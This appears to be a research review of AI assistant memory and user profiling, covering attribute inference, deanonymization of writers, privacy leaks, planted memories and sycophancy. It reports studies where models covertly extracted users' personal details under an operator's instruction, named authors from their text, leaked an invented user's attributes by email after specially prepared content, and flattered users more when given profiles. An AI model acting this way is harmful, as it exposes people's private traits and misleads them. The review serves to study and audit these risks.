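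An entry can also be accurate when ChatGPT writes it and misleading later. Zaman and Hoque describe users who asked about a passing symptom and whose saved notes read like a lasting condition, such as a persistent dry cough with an evening fever. They give examples, with details altered to protect the users, but don't report how many such cases they found. When they tried the feature themselves, ChatGPT did not always display its "memory updated" notice. A user who relied on the notices could miss an entry like this when it was easiest to correct.

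### Rewording a question before sending it

Dash and colleagues also built Attribution Shield, a tool that tries to keep ChatGPT from saving sensitive memories. It uses openly available language models to predict what ChatGPT would save from a message, point out the personal data and suggest a less revealing version. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

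The researchers either trained the models on about 87 examples from five participants or put ten examples in the prompt. They tested the rewording on about 36 messages. GPT-4o judged 94% of the trained models' rewordings more private than the originals, and all of the prompted models' rewordings. Human annotators found that the answers remained useful in 87% of cases for the trained models and 91% for the prompted ones.

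This small test measured whether the new wording revealed less about the user, not whether ChatGPT would save a memory from it. ChatGPT might still do so, since in the Nirvana example it saved a note about the participant's taste even though they had said nothing about it. If Marta asked "What are some inexpensive meals that give steady energy at night?", she wouldn't mention herself, but the system could still conclude that she works nights and has little money. Rewording is likely to work better for names and diagnoses than for inferences like these.

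### These files contain saved memories only

All the donated entries are saved memories from ChatGPT's older system. The researchers had finished collecting them by February 2026, before OpenAI introduced the current version of synthesized memory, so the percentages above may not apply to the newer profiles.

Repeating the studies on the new system may be difficult. Zaman and Hoque report that, as far as they could tell in September 2026, ChatGPT's export no longer contained memory entries. They also found no memory field in exports from Claude or Gemini, although Anthropic says Claude's export includes memory. Even if companies supply the finished profile, researchers would also need some record of which conversations led to each sentence, which the bio tool once provided.

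No published study appears to have examined synthesized profiles from real users. In the closest study, *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) created two fictional people with 83 personal attributes each and had them chat with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika in June and July 2026. They then deleted the chats, kept the memory, and compared each memory page with the answers to direct questions such as "Do you remember my age?"

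On average, the questions drew out 21 percentage points more of the attributes than the pages displayed. Gemini and Copilot, which displayed none, account for much of that average. The gap was 31 points for ChatGPT, 10 for Replika and zero for Claude. Claude's page and its answers each contained 25% of the attributes, but together they contained 31%, so some facts came out in its answers without appearing on the page. This counts against Anthropic's claim that the page lists everything.

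Jarin and colleagues used free accounts, and OpenAI gave its new system to paying users first, so their ChatGPT results may come from the older system. The researchers also wrote every fact about the two people into the chats. Their comparison therefore tests whether a memory page is complete, but it can't measure how often a synthesized profile draws a false conclusion about a real person.

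## How much can a model infer beyond what a person says?

*Attribute inference* means estimating someone's age, home, income, health or identity from text that doesn't state it. Researchers have tested how well a language model can do this when given a person's writing and asked to make such estimates.

### How small clues combine

Marta's two requests contain more clues than she would probably expect. The letter to her landlord includes the sum she owes. The currency points to a country, and the size of the rent makes some cities more likely than others. Her night work rules out many jobs, and her first name suggests that she is a woman.

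Clues about Marta's income can add up, as these invented numbers show. Suppose 20% of users have a low income, or odds of 1 to 4. If low-income users are twice as likely as others to ask for cheap meals, her first request moves the odds to 2 to 4. If they are also four times as likely to ask for a letter about late rent, her second request moves the odds to 8 to 4, a probability of 67%. The true figure would probably be lower, because one bad month could prompt both requests. Even at 67%, a third of the people who send these messages, including Marta, don't have a low income.

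A rare clue can reveal more about a person than several common ones. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a comment about getting stuck at a junction waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, inferred that the writer was in Melbourne, because drivers there make that unusual turn.

### The first tests

Staab and colleagues collected 5,814 comments from 520 public Reddit profiles. They read the comments themselves and labelled up to eight attributes for each person, including age, location, income and relationship status. They kept only the labels they were at least "quite certain" about. GPT-4 then received the comments alone, without web search. Its first guess matched 85.5% of the labels, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2%. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%, from only 40 labels).

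The researchers inferred these labels, with help from search engines and the names of the forums, so the score measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers. If Marta's messages had been in the test, a reader might well have written "low income", and GPT-4 would have earned a point for making the same mistake. The researchers were confident of only 1,066 of the 4,160 possible labels (eight attributes for each of 520 people). The score leaves out the rest, roughly three quarters, so GPT-4's accuracy on them is unknown.

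*Language Models Model Us*, a 2024 research post, avoided this problem by using 2012 dating profiles in which people had described themselves. GPT-3.5, a weaker OpenAI model, predicted five attributes from about 300 words by each person, again without web search. Most of the experiments used 300 profiles.

| Attribute | Accuracy of always choosing the most common answer | Accuracy of GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
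| Gender | 50% | 86% |
| Ethnicity | 60% | 82% |
| College education | 56% | 79% |
| Age, over or under 30 | 53% | 66% |
| Sexual orientation | 93% | 67% |

The last row is the most useful to an auditor. GPT-3.5 was 67% accurate, whereas a program that answered "straight" every time would have been 93% accurate. GPT-3.5 was wrong about 33% of the sample, and at most 7% of the sample was gay or bisexual, so at least a quarter of the sample were straight people it mislabelled.

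### Rare traits and false alarms

A trait's *base rate* is the share of people who have it. When the base rate is low, even a good classifier can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose a classifier looks for a health condition that 5% of people have. Its sensitivity is 85%, meaning it flags 85% of the people with the condition, and its specificity is 85%, meaning it clears 85% of the people without it.

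Among 2,000 people, 100 have the condition and the classifier flags 85 of them. It also flags 15% of the other 1,900, which is 285 people. The share of flagged people who really have the condition is

85 ÷ (85 + 285) ≈ 23%

The same classifier would be right about 85% of the people it flagged if half the population had the condition. Many attributes people most want to keep private, such as a particular illness or a minority religion, are uncommon, so false alarms are a bigger problem when inferring them than when inferring gender.

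Probabilities would help, as long as they are *calibrated*, meaning that about 80% of the guesses a model rates at 80% turn out to be right. *Language Models Model Us* found that GPT-3.5's probabilities were not calibrated. It measured them with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the predicted probabilities and the truth and runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. Adjusting the probabilities of the model's guesses about gender improved the score from 0.27 to 0.17 but hardly changed accuracy, so the model had been choosing sensible answers with the wrong degree of confidence. A memory note usually records no confidence, so a 60% guess and a 99% guess about Marta's budget could produce the same sentence.

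GPT-3.5 may have seen the 2012 dating profiles in training, so the post also included a test on student essays too recent to have been in the training data. Accuracy on gender was 80% on the essays, compared with 90% on the profiles. Prior exposure to the profiles may explain some of the drop, but the essays were also on set topics and contained less about the students.

### Guesses from real chat histories

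*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) is the closest test to an assistant's situation. The researchers used 1,057 donated ChatGPT histories from Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, along with what the donors said about themselves. Llama 3.3, an open model from 2024, first removed messages in which people stated things like their age or gender. The same model then guessed each person's age group, gender and country from the remaining messages, without web search.

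The researchers scored the guesses with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (how often the model is right when it applies a label) with recall (what share of the people who fit that label it finds).

| Attribute | Always choosing the most common answer | Conventional classifier | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age group | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

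The inference of country is the most impressive result and also the least certain. Zaman and Garimella say in their introduction that they removed named places, but their methods section describes using the place-name search only to count disclosures. The filter that removed messages looked for age, gender, family role, religion and ethnicity. A question about a bank in Lagos could have stayed in, and a model would need little inference to place its author in Nigeria. Brazilians also revealed their country by writing in Portuguese.

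The errors were concentrated in particular groups. Llama 3.3 recognized only half of the women and none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. It placed about half of the Pakistani users in the wrong country, often the USA or Britain. In its written explanations, it treated technical topics as a sign of a man and fluent English as a sign of an American. These explanations may not reflect how the model reached its answers, but they fit the pattern of errors. An assistant could therefore infer that a woman who asks about Linux is a man, and more conversations about Linux might only reinforce the error.

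For 212 Indian participants, income was harder to infer from ChatGPT histories than education was, with an F1 score of 0.56 compared with 0.78. A newer model might do better, but guesses about Marta's finances would probably still be among the less reliable entries in her profile.

*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) describes a single conversation from which a model correctly inferred 15 of 21 attributes, including clinical ones. This was the most extreme case in the study, so it is weak evidence of how much a model can infer from a typical chat.

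### Recognizing a writer

Identity is the most specific attribute a model can infer, and in 2026 some models became good at inferring it. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes how Claude Opus 4.7 named her from unpublished drafts, including text from her school days. SFist's *writer discovers claude opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026) reports that a friend got the same result on another computer, which suggests that Claude didn't get her name from her account. In *Claude knows who you are* (2026), a much less famous blogger cleared all custom instructions, changed the account name to "Unknown Visitor" and opened an incognito chat, and Claude still identified the blogger from the writing. Without such precautions, the experiment may only test the assistant's memory of the user.

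Iyyer (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, reports a much larger test. The models received one text and a simple question about who wrote it, with no web access, list of candidates or writing samples. Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of about 15,000 peer reviews written for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. It also gave the correct username for 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. 一水 (2026), in *审稿人匿名的时代结束了！Claude一句话就能找出谁是谁*, a Chinese news report on the research, gives results for other models on the same reviews, with 37.7% for Gemini 4 Argon, 22.3% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 5.4% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Someone picking at random from a full list of the 3,342 reviewers would be right about 0.03% of the time.

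The organizers had never made these reviews public, so the models can't have memorized them. But the models had seen other writing by the same people in training, and Iyyer found that accuracy depends on this exposure. Subject matter may have helped as well as style, because researchers tend to review papers close to their own work. If Marta has published almost nothing, a model probably can't identify her this way. She could get a rough idea of whether it can by asking how familiar it is with her, since the answer predicts whether it can identify someone's writing.

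### Finding a person through facts

People who have published little may still be identifiable from their circumstances. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave summaries of posts by 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, to an AI agent that could search the web. All of the users had linked to their LinkedIn pages on their profiles, so the researchers could check the agent's answers. A language model first removed the links and other direct identifiers. The agent correctly named 226 people (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

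The same researchers ran a matching test without web search. They started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. Language models summarized every account, software shortlisted the most similar ones, and stronger models compared the shortlisted accounts and rated their confidence in the matches. When set so that 99% of its matches were right, the system found 45.1% of those people's accounts. An older method based on fixed attributes, such as employer and city, found 0.1%.

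Someone who links a forum account to LinkedIn isn't trying very hard to hide, so these people were probably easier to find than most. Every one of them also had an account to find. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for what happens when many people don't:

precision = πT ÷ (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of people who have a matching account. T is the share of those people whom the system matches correctly, and M is the share it matches with the wrong account. F is the share of people without a matching account whom the system matches with some account anyway. When π is small, even a tiny F produces more false matches than true ones, which is the base-rate problem again.

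The researchers estimate from a test on Reddit histories that if only one person in 10,000 had a match, their method would still find 9% of matchable people at 90% precision. To do that, it could wrongly match no more than about one in a million people who have no match. The test included only 5,000 such people, far too few to measure such a low rate. If the rate were really one in 5,000, precision would be about 4%. The extrapolation to rare matches is therefore much less certain than the result for matchable people, which is solid.

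It is also hard to tell how much an agent finds by searching and how much the model already knows. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) separated the two using 822 invented interviews. A language model wrote them from public details about real people, so the people's own style couldn't identify them. The five best set-ups, all with web search, identified 47% to 48% of the people. Three open models without search still identified 15% to 28%, so cutting off web access doesn't remove the risk.

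These were people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to their own websites. When Wen and Li examined 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published without names, they verified matches for 43 people, or 3.4%. They may have missed some, but 3.4% is probably closer than 48% to the risk for someone like Marta.

The models' confidence labels were often a good guide to which answers were right. For the six strongest set-ups with search, between 18% and 45% of all proposed names were right, compared with between 89% and 97% of those marked as high confidence. But the labels' reliability doesn't carry over to other conditions. Of the names that DeepSeek V4 Flash marked as very high confidence, 99% were right with search and only 55% without it.

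### Can rewriting hide the clues?

The usual defence is to remove names and places, but this was already weak in 2023. Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments they were studying through a commercial anonymizer that deleted every location it detected, and GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from about 86% to 55%. The tool was much less effective against indirect clues, such as the hook turn, than against details people had stated outright.

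In *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025), 240 people in the USA read short texts and guessed which attributes a model could infer from them. They did little better than chance. After learning the answer, they tried to rewrite each text to block the inference, and succeeded 28% of the time. ChatGPT did better at the same task, while Rescriber, a tool that removes personal details, did worse. Most participants paraphrased, which was the least effective strategy. Making details more general or ambiguous worked better.

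Wen and Li compared several defences on 143 of their interviews, each of which at least one model had identified. The percentages are averages over 12 set-ups.

| Change | People identified |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Mask names, places and organizations | 62% |
| Mask them and paraphrase the text | 46% |
| Delete passages chosen by a model trained on earlier attacks | 35% |
| Replace true details with plausible false ones | 34% |
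| Instruct the identifying model to protect privacy | 22% |

The averages don't show the large gap between older and newer models. Masking reduced the success rate of GPT-4.1 Mini, a model from 2025, from 42% to 27%. For Kimi K3, a much stronger model, the rate fell only from 97% to 85%. False details didn't always work either, because some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and kept their original answer.

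Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) report a larger improvement in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*. Their method rewrites revealing words and optimizes the text so that a model refuses to make the inference. Inference accuracy fell from around 50% to below 5% on openly available models. Some clues remain in the text, though, so a model that doesn't refuse could still infer the author's attributes.

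All these defences depend on the text still being useful after rewriting. That may be true of an interview in a research archive, but Marta wants an answer to her question. She could replace "night shifts" with "irregular hours" and get a worse meal plan. Tools such as Attribution Shield have the same problem, because a clue is often the detail the assistant needs.

### When nobody asks for a guess

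Nearly all these scores come from prompts that tell a model to guess, so they measure what it can infer when asked. They don't show whether an assistant inferred something like Marta's income while planning her meals, or whether it kept the conclusion.

An operator could instruct an assistant to draw out personal information. Staab and colleagues told GPT-4 to act as a pleasant companion while secretly trying to learn the user's location, age and sex. It got 59% of these right over 224 conversations, but GPT-4 also played the users, and real people might have been more or less careful about what they revealed.

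*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents linked some records to individuals even when their task didn't ask them to identify anyone. They did so more often when asked. In a separate test, agents asked to identify people from sparse Netflix film-rating data recovered 79.2% of identities, compared with 56.0% for a classical matching method.

A model may find a person's name and leave it out of its answer. When Wen and Li told Gemini 3.1 Pro to protect privacy, it named nobody in the 143 interviews, but its search results had included the person's name in 62% of them.

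## What harm can a stored or hidden profile do?

Marta benefits when her assistant remembers that she works nights, because she doesn't have to explain it each time she asks for a meal plan. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use such memories by giving 18 of them short lists of memories about invented users, along with 100 questions that called for some of those memories. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, used all the relevant memories in 98% of cases, and the median was 83.5%. Like OpenAI's evaluations, this test measures whether an answer uses the right facts, not whether the person ends up better off, though a meal plan that ignores Marta's night shifts is plainly worse for her.

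Models that were better at using relevant memories were not always better at leaving out irrelevant ones. In another 200 cases, the memories were irrelevant to the question. Gemini 3 Pro failed 4% of the cases where memories were helpful, but irrelevant memories distorted its answers in 59.5% of the cases where they were not. GPT-5.2 failed 23% of the helpful cases and 4% of the irrelevant ones. The researchers searched for cases that made models fail and counted a failure if any one of three answers went wrong, so the failure rates for irrelevant memories are much higher than a typical user would see.

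### Information in the wrong setting

Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity*, information should be shared according to the norms of the setting where someone first disclosed it. When a patient tells a doctor about an illness, the doctor may tell a specialist but not the patient's employer. Whether sharing a fact violates privacy therefore depends on who receives it and why, so an auditor has to know both.

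In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models follow such norms. They invented ten people with an average of 147 attributes each, including incomes, diagnoses and legal troubles. For each person, a model received all the memories and wrote messages for about 46 tasks, such as applying for a loan. GPT-5 labelled which attributes each task required and which the message should leave out. It did so in three roles, one distrustful about privacy, one pragmatic and one unconcerned, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. A typical task had about 7 attributes to share and 84 to withhold.

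They calculated two scores:

violation = attributes revealed at least once where they should be withheld ÷ attributes that at least one task requires withholding

completeness = average share of the necessary attributes that a message includes

| Model | Violation, over five attempts at each task | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
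| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

Revealing a detail once counts as a violation, so the score rises as the model writes more messages. If a model has a 10% chance of revealing a detail each time it writes a message, it has a 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, chance of doing so at least once in five attempts. GPT-5's score was 0.1% after one task, 9.6% after 40 tasks and 25.1% with five attempts at each of the 40. Most people send one version of a letter, so 9.6% is closer to ordinary use. They can also delete a detail before sending the letter, unless the assistant sends it for them.

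Some slips were serious. A message to a landlord about a lease mentioned that the tenant's nursing licence had been suspended, and one to an emergency room mentioned a withheld bonus. More often, the models chose the right topic but the wrong details. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office 82% of the financial facts the office needed, along with 14% of those it shouldn't have had. Telling GPT-5 to be more careful about privacy reduced violations but also completeness.

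Newer models seem to do better. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) reports violation scores of 2.6% for GPT-5.5 and 16.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These aren't directly comparable with the 2025 scores, because the original labels weren't available and GPT-5.5 produced new ones. Being scored against its own labels may also have helped GPT-5.5. But much of the improvement is probably real, because two small, older Qwen models scored 45% and 51% against the same new labels.

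The labels are debatable. GPT-5.5 labeled it necessary for an employee explaining a change in productivity to mention having missed no work "since becoming sober". Many people would rather keep that from a performance review committee. According to *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026), many CIMemories entries make sense only alongside others, so they are hard to test separately.

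A good score may not last, either. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) warns that further training for helpfulness can make a model disclose sensitive memories without being asked, such as by mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application. An auditor would need to repeat the test after each update.

### Plans and guesses that become facts

When an assistant misunderstands Marta, the mistake usually ends with the chat, but if the system stores it, later conversations start from that mistake.

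*AgentMemGate* (Sharma, Fowlersmith and Maamari, 2026) describes a user who is "thinking about maybe moving to Seattle". The system records Seattle as the user's home, and three weeks later the assistant uses Seattle to make a booking "near where I live". The researchers ran two memory tools, Mem0 and Graphiti, on 147 invented conversations, most of which included a plan that the person later carried out, abandoned or left open. Of the plans that never came true, Mem0 presented 35.2% as current fact at some point, and Graphiti 27.3%.

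Mem0 still answered 78.9% of the questions correctly at the end of the conversations, partly because people often say later what they decided. A test that checks only the final answer would miss a booking made in the wrong city earlier in the conversation.

Whether an assistant stores a plan as a fact depends largely on how it writes its notes. In a smaller test with 40 plans that never came true, a process that recorded values literally stored 87.5% of them as facts while they were still open, compared with 2.5% for a process that recorded plans as plans. Sharma and colleagues also built a filter that keeps a plan out of the profile until the user confirms it. The filter reduced the literal process's errors to zero, though some errors remained on a harder set of conversations. They found only 16 such plans in existing public data whose outcome they could follow, so how often this error happens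 in real chats is unknown.

Notes can also lose the limits that a user put on a remark. *The Memory Trap* (2026) studied AI agents that write notes for their own later use. When a user gave permission for something, 69% to 94% of Claude models' notes turned it into a standing rule, compared with 15% of GPT-5.6's. But after a user said "you should prioritize speed here", GPT-5.6's notes increased its rate of unsafe actions in later tasks by 12 to 22 percentage points. Giving it a transcript of the same session instead had almost no effect, so the harm came from the way it had summarized the remark.

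An ordinary assistant could turn Marta's "I need to spend less this month" into "prefers cheap options". If she then chose one of the cheap products it recommended, her choice would seem to confirm that preference.

### Answers that agree too much or leave things out

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users when it should correct them. A profile could increase it by giving the model more of the user's opinions and self-image to reflect.

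Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested how information about a user affects sycophancy. First, 38 students at US colleges used a chatbot for two weeks. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, which were adapted from Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models answered with no information about the student, with the student's full conversations, or with a memory profile based on those conversations. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the poster had done anything wrong.

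| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with full conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. Jain and colleagues suggest that the accompanying instruction to personalize may matter more than the information about the user. If so, an auditor who tests a profile without the product's real instructions could get the wrong result.

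The students also rated explanations of political topics that two of the models wrote. The explanations moved closer to a student's own views, by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, only when the model could infer those views accurately.

A larger study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), found a much smaller effect. It tested 14 models on 3,298 messages from invented users and counted only inappropriate agreement. Placing the user's profile directly before the message increased such agreement by about 7 percentage points. Conversations with a different invented user also increased it, while long neutral text slightly reduced it. Some of the effect therefore seems to come from personal, social context, even when it describes the wrong person.

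The two studies differ in their questions, models and instructions, so the 7-point result doesn't refute the 45-point one. The median model in PersistBench failed 97.8% of the sycophancy cases, but the researchers had again searched for difficult cases, and many models were sycophantic even without memories. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) gave nine models random user profiles and found that the profiles' effect on independent judgment depended on the model's role.

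After an April 2025 update made ChatGPT too agreeable, OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on sycophancy* that memory sometimes made the problem worse, but said it had no evidence of a broad increase (quoted in Willison, 2025). Memory can increase sycophancy, but the size of the effect varies so much that an auditor has to measure it for each product.

A profile can also narrow an answer without flattering anyone. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, asked 100 open-ended questions on behalf of 50 invented people and calculated:

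useful-item recall = useful options that the answer includes ÷ all options that would be useful to that person

One study of 13 models reports that profiles and retrieved memories worsened the results for narrowing by an average of 41.7%. This harm is hard for a user to notice. Marta, for example, can't judge a phone contract that her assistant never mentions.

A stored preference can make an assistant leave out critical information. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested how stored preferences affect answers in 100 scenarios. With neutral memories, five models left out a critical item in 4% to 16% of answers. In each model's worst condition, the rate was 93% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite but 12% for GPT-6 Luna and 14% for Claude Haiku 5.5. A preference for short answers could lead an assistant to leave out a contract's exit fee when it answers Marta, even though the preference looks harmless on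 a memory page.

### Advertising and persuasion

ChatGPT shows ads below its answers on the Free and Go plans in some regions. To choose an ad, OpenAI considers the current conversation, the ad itself and the advertiser's hints about suitable contexts. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* shows a separate switch that lets past chats and memory help select ads. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads Go Live With User Ad Controls* reports that this switch was greyed out on an account with memory disabled.

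Turning off personalization stops OpenAI from using other chats, ad history and ad topics to choose ads, but OpenAI still chooses ads based on the current chat. Marta could switch off every option and still see an ad for a budgeting app under her landlord letter. She can also clear her ad data and ask why a particular ad appeared.

Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes a narrower practice, in which OpenAI doesn't yet use earlier chats to pick ads and asks users before personalizing them. The accounts may differ because of date or region, since personalized ads weren't initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Users can check their own settings instead of relying on either description.

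OpenAI says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers and that it keeps conversations private from advertisers. But an advertiser could still learn about a user from a click. If an ad appears mainly beside chats about late rent, the people who click it have probably been discussing late rent. At Meta, the ads a person views can also shape the interests that Meta AI uses.

In an experiment, Chen and colleagues made a chatbot deny that there were direct flights to Hawaii. A company could use a profile in a similar way to steer purchases without showing an ad, and the user would see only an ordinary recommendation.

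### Leaks and tampering

A stored profile gathers details from years of chats in one place, so a single leak can reveal far more than one conversation would. In a proof of concept by Jarin and colleagues, Gemini could use memory and send emails. Its emails disclosed 59 of an invented user's 83 attributes at least once, including a home address and a miscarriage. The researchers treat this as an attack using specially prepared content, so it is evidence that such a leak can happen but doesn't show how often leaks occur.

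After the researchers deleted both chats and memories, direct questions still recovered personal details 26.7% of the time from ChatGPT, 23.8% from Copilot, 0.6% from Claude and never from Gemini. The researchers had chosen unusual details to make lucky guesses unlikely. Deletions can take time to spread through a system, which might explain some of the results.

Someone could also tamper with a memory. Assistants process text their users didn't write, such as forwarded emails, and this text can cause them to save things the user never meant to store. In the same study, pasting in such text increased the share of attributes in memory by about 25 percentage points for Copilot, 16 for Claude and 11 for Gemini. These were the invented users' own details, but an attacker might be able to plant false ones. A false memory could affect every later conversation until someone found and removed it.

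### What a visible memory page can prevent

A memory page is most useful for finding stored errors, because Marta can check each line against what she knows about her own life. It is less useful for keeping a true fact from the wrong person. The nurse whose licence was suspended might want the assistant to mention the suspension to a lawyer but not to a landlord, and deleting the entry would prevent both. ChatGPT's option to specify when a topic should come up is closer to what the nurse needs.

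A page that shows users their profile does little to prevent sycophancy, since an accurate profile can cause it too. In PersistBench, models often deferred to users when stored memories described them as experts. Someone checking the page would probably leave "has ten years of nursing experience" alone if it were true. The page can also create a risk on a shared phone, because a partner could read in a minute what might take hours to find in the chats.

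Developers can reduce several of these harms by retrieving fewer memories, but this can also remove most of the benefit of remembering. When Pulipaka and colleagues retrieved only memories that closely resembled the question, the failure rate fell from 50% to zero for irrelevant memories and from 88% to 14% for sycophancy, but it rose from 20% to 97% in cases where memories should have helped. Better instructions were more promising. An instruction to separate relevant from irrelevant memories and never treat a user's opinions as fact reduced both harms while keeping more of the benefit.

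None of this applies to the latent user model, which could lead the assistant to omit the better phone contracts from its answer even when memory is off.

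## What can be learned by questioning the assistant and comparing its answers?

Anyone with an account can send the assistant messages and study its replies, without access to its activations. An auditor can ask the assistant what it has inferred about the user, have it repeat the text in its context, work out its assumptions from ordinary answers, or change a detail about the user and see whether the answers change.

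### Asking the assistant what it thinks

Marta could ask, "What do you think my income is?" A reply of "probably low" would show what the model can infer from her messages, but not whether that inference shaped her meal plan, because the model may have made it only when she asked. A model can also decline to guess an attribute that influences its other answers.

Choi and colleagues tested direct asking on PRISM, a collection of real chatbot conversations whose participants had also completed a survey about themselves. They asked two sizes of Llama 3.1 for the user's gender, as an open question ("What gender do you think I am?") and as multiple choice. They then compared the replies with those of a decoder, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

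Asking the smaller Llama directly produced the participant's stated gender 56% of the time, and the decoder produced it 61% of the time. For the larger Llama, the open question matched 26% of the time, multiple choice 6% and the decoder 47%. Picking options at random would do far better than 6%, so the larger model was probably avoiding the question. Choi and colleagues suggest that asking directly may become less reliable as models become more capable. The smaller Llama may have answered more often because it hadn't been trained to refuse.

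The decoder's 47% isn't impressive either, since a coin toss between "man" and "woman" would be right for about half of the men and women in any sample. The result is therefore better evidence that asking directly failed than that the decoder succeeded. These scores also measure agreement with the survey rather than with the model's beliefs, because the researchers couldn't find a neutral question that would reveal what the larger model assumed.

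Gender may be an unusually hard case, since models often learn to be careful about it. Direct questions worked well for several other attributes, particularly when the smaller model was given multiple-choice questions. Marta would probably learn more by asking what job the assistant thinks she has than by asking about her gender.

The multiple-choice questions from Holmov and colleagues cover 13 attributes, including gender, continent and politics, as well as the user's intent and emotional state. The Llama result is a reason to be cautious about answers on sensitive attributes. However, some of their questions refer to "this user" rather than "me", which may make a model more likely to answer.

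Marta can get a more useful reply by also asking for the evidence behind each inference. In *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), models received three facts about a user and had to list every claim they could infer, mark each one as stated or inferred, and explain why. An explanation such as "late rent suggests a low income" would give Marta something to correct. The models also classified the claims in their own personalized answers as grounded claims, reasonable inferences, stereotypes or fabrications. The paper's full title describes this kind of self-monitoring as misleading, so Marta shouldn't treat the classifications as conclusive.

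### Asking what affected an answer

Users often want to know why an assistant said something, but they may be able to check only part of its explanation. When Willison asked ChatGPT about the Half Moon Bay sign in his dog's picture, it said he had mentioned the town before, which he could check against his chats. It also said the sign matched the gravel and plants in his photo, but he had no way to check whether that had affected the picture.

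*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) defines two errors in such explanations. A model makes an omission error when some information influenced its answer and it doesn't list that information. It makes a false attribution when it lists information that had no influence. The paper combines the two rates into one score:

balanced accuracy = 1 − (omission rate + false-attribution rate) ÷ 2

Suppose an assistant always tells Marta that none of her memories affected its answer. Its omission rate is 100% and its false-attribution rate is 0%, so it scores 0.5. An assistant that always lists every memory also scores 0.5, as does one that picks memories at random. To calculate the score, an auditor has to know what influenced each answer, which the assistant's explanation alone can't establish.

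Marta might also ask, "Would you treat me differently if you thought I was poor?" *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared what models predicted about their own behavior with what they did. When researchers described a situation and asked directly, the correlation between the two was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was 0.22 when the model had to choose which of two situations was more likely to produce the behavior. The models also understated their harmful behavior. These results give Marta little reason to trust an assistant that assures her it treats everyone alike, although the tests weren't about user models.

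### Assumptions about what the user wants

An assistant may also make assumptions about why a person is writing. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, asked models for their three most likely assumptions about a user, with a probability for each. One message came from a person who ignored reserved parking signs at supermarkets and wondered whether that was wrong. GPT-4o assigned a probability of 0.5 to the person being frustrated with the signs, 0.3 to wanting justification and 0.2 to rebelling against norms.

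On questions about personal conflicts and advice, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in these descriptions, appearing in 12% to 16% of responses on average. For posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, it appeared in 28% of responses from GPT-4o and 27% from Gemini. On a more general collection of chats, the common phrases were mostly about creative writing.

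The researchers also had models score nine assumptions, such as that the user wants emotional support or that the user is right, from 0 to 1. They did this for eight very long transcripts from six people who had suffered serious psychological harm during delusional conversations with AI. The assumptions that Cheng and colleagues linked to sycophancy grew stronger over the conversations for GPT-4o and Gemini. They weakened for Llama 3.3, possibly because it handles long texts less well.

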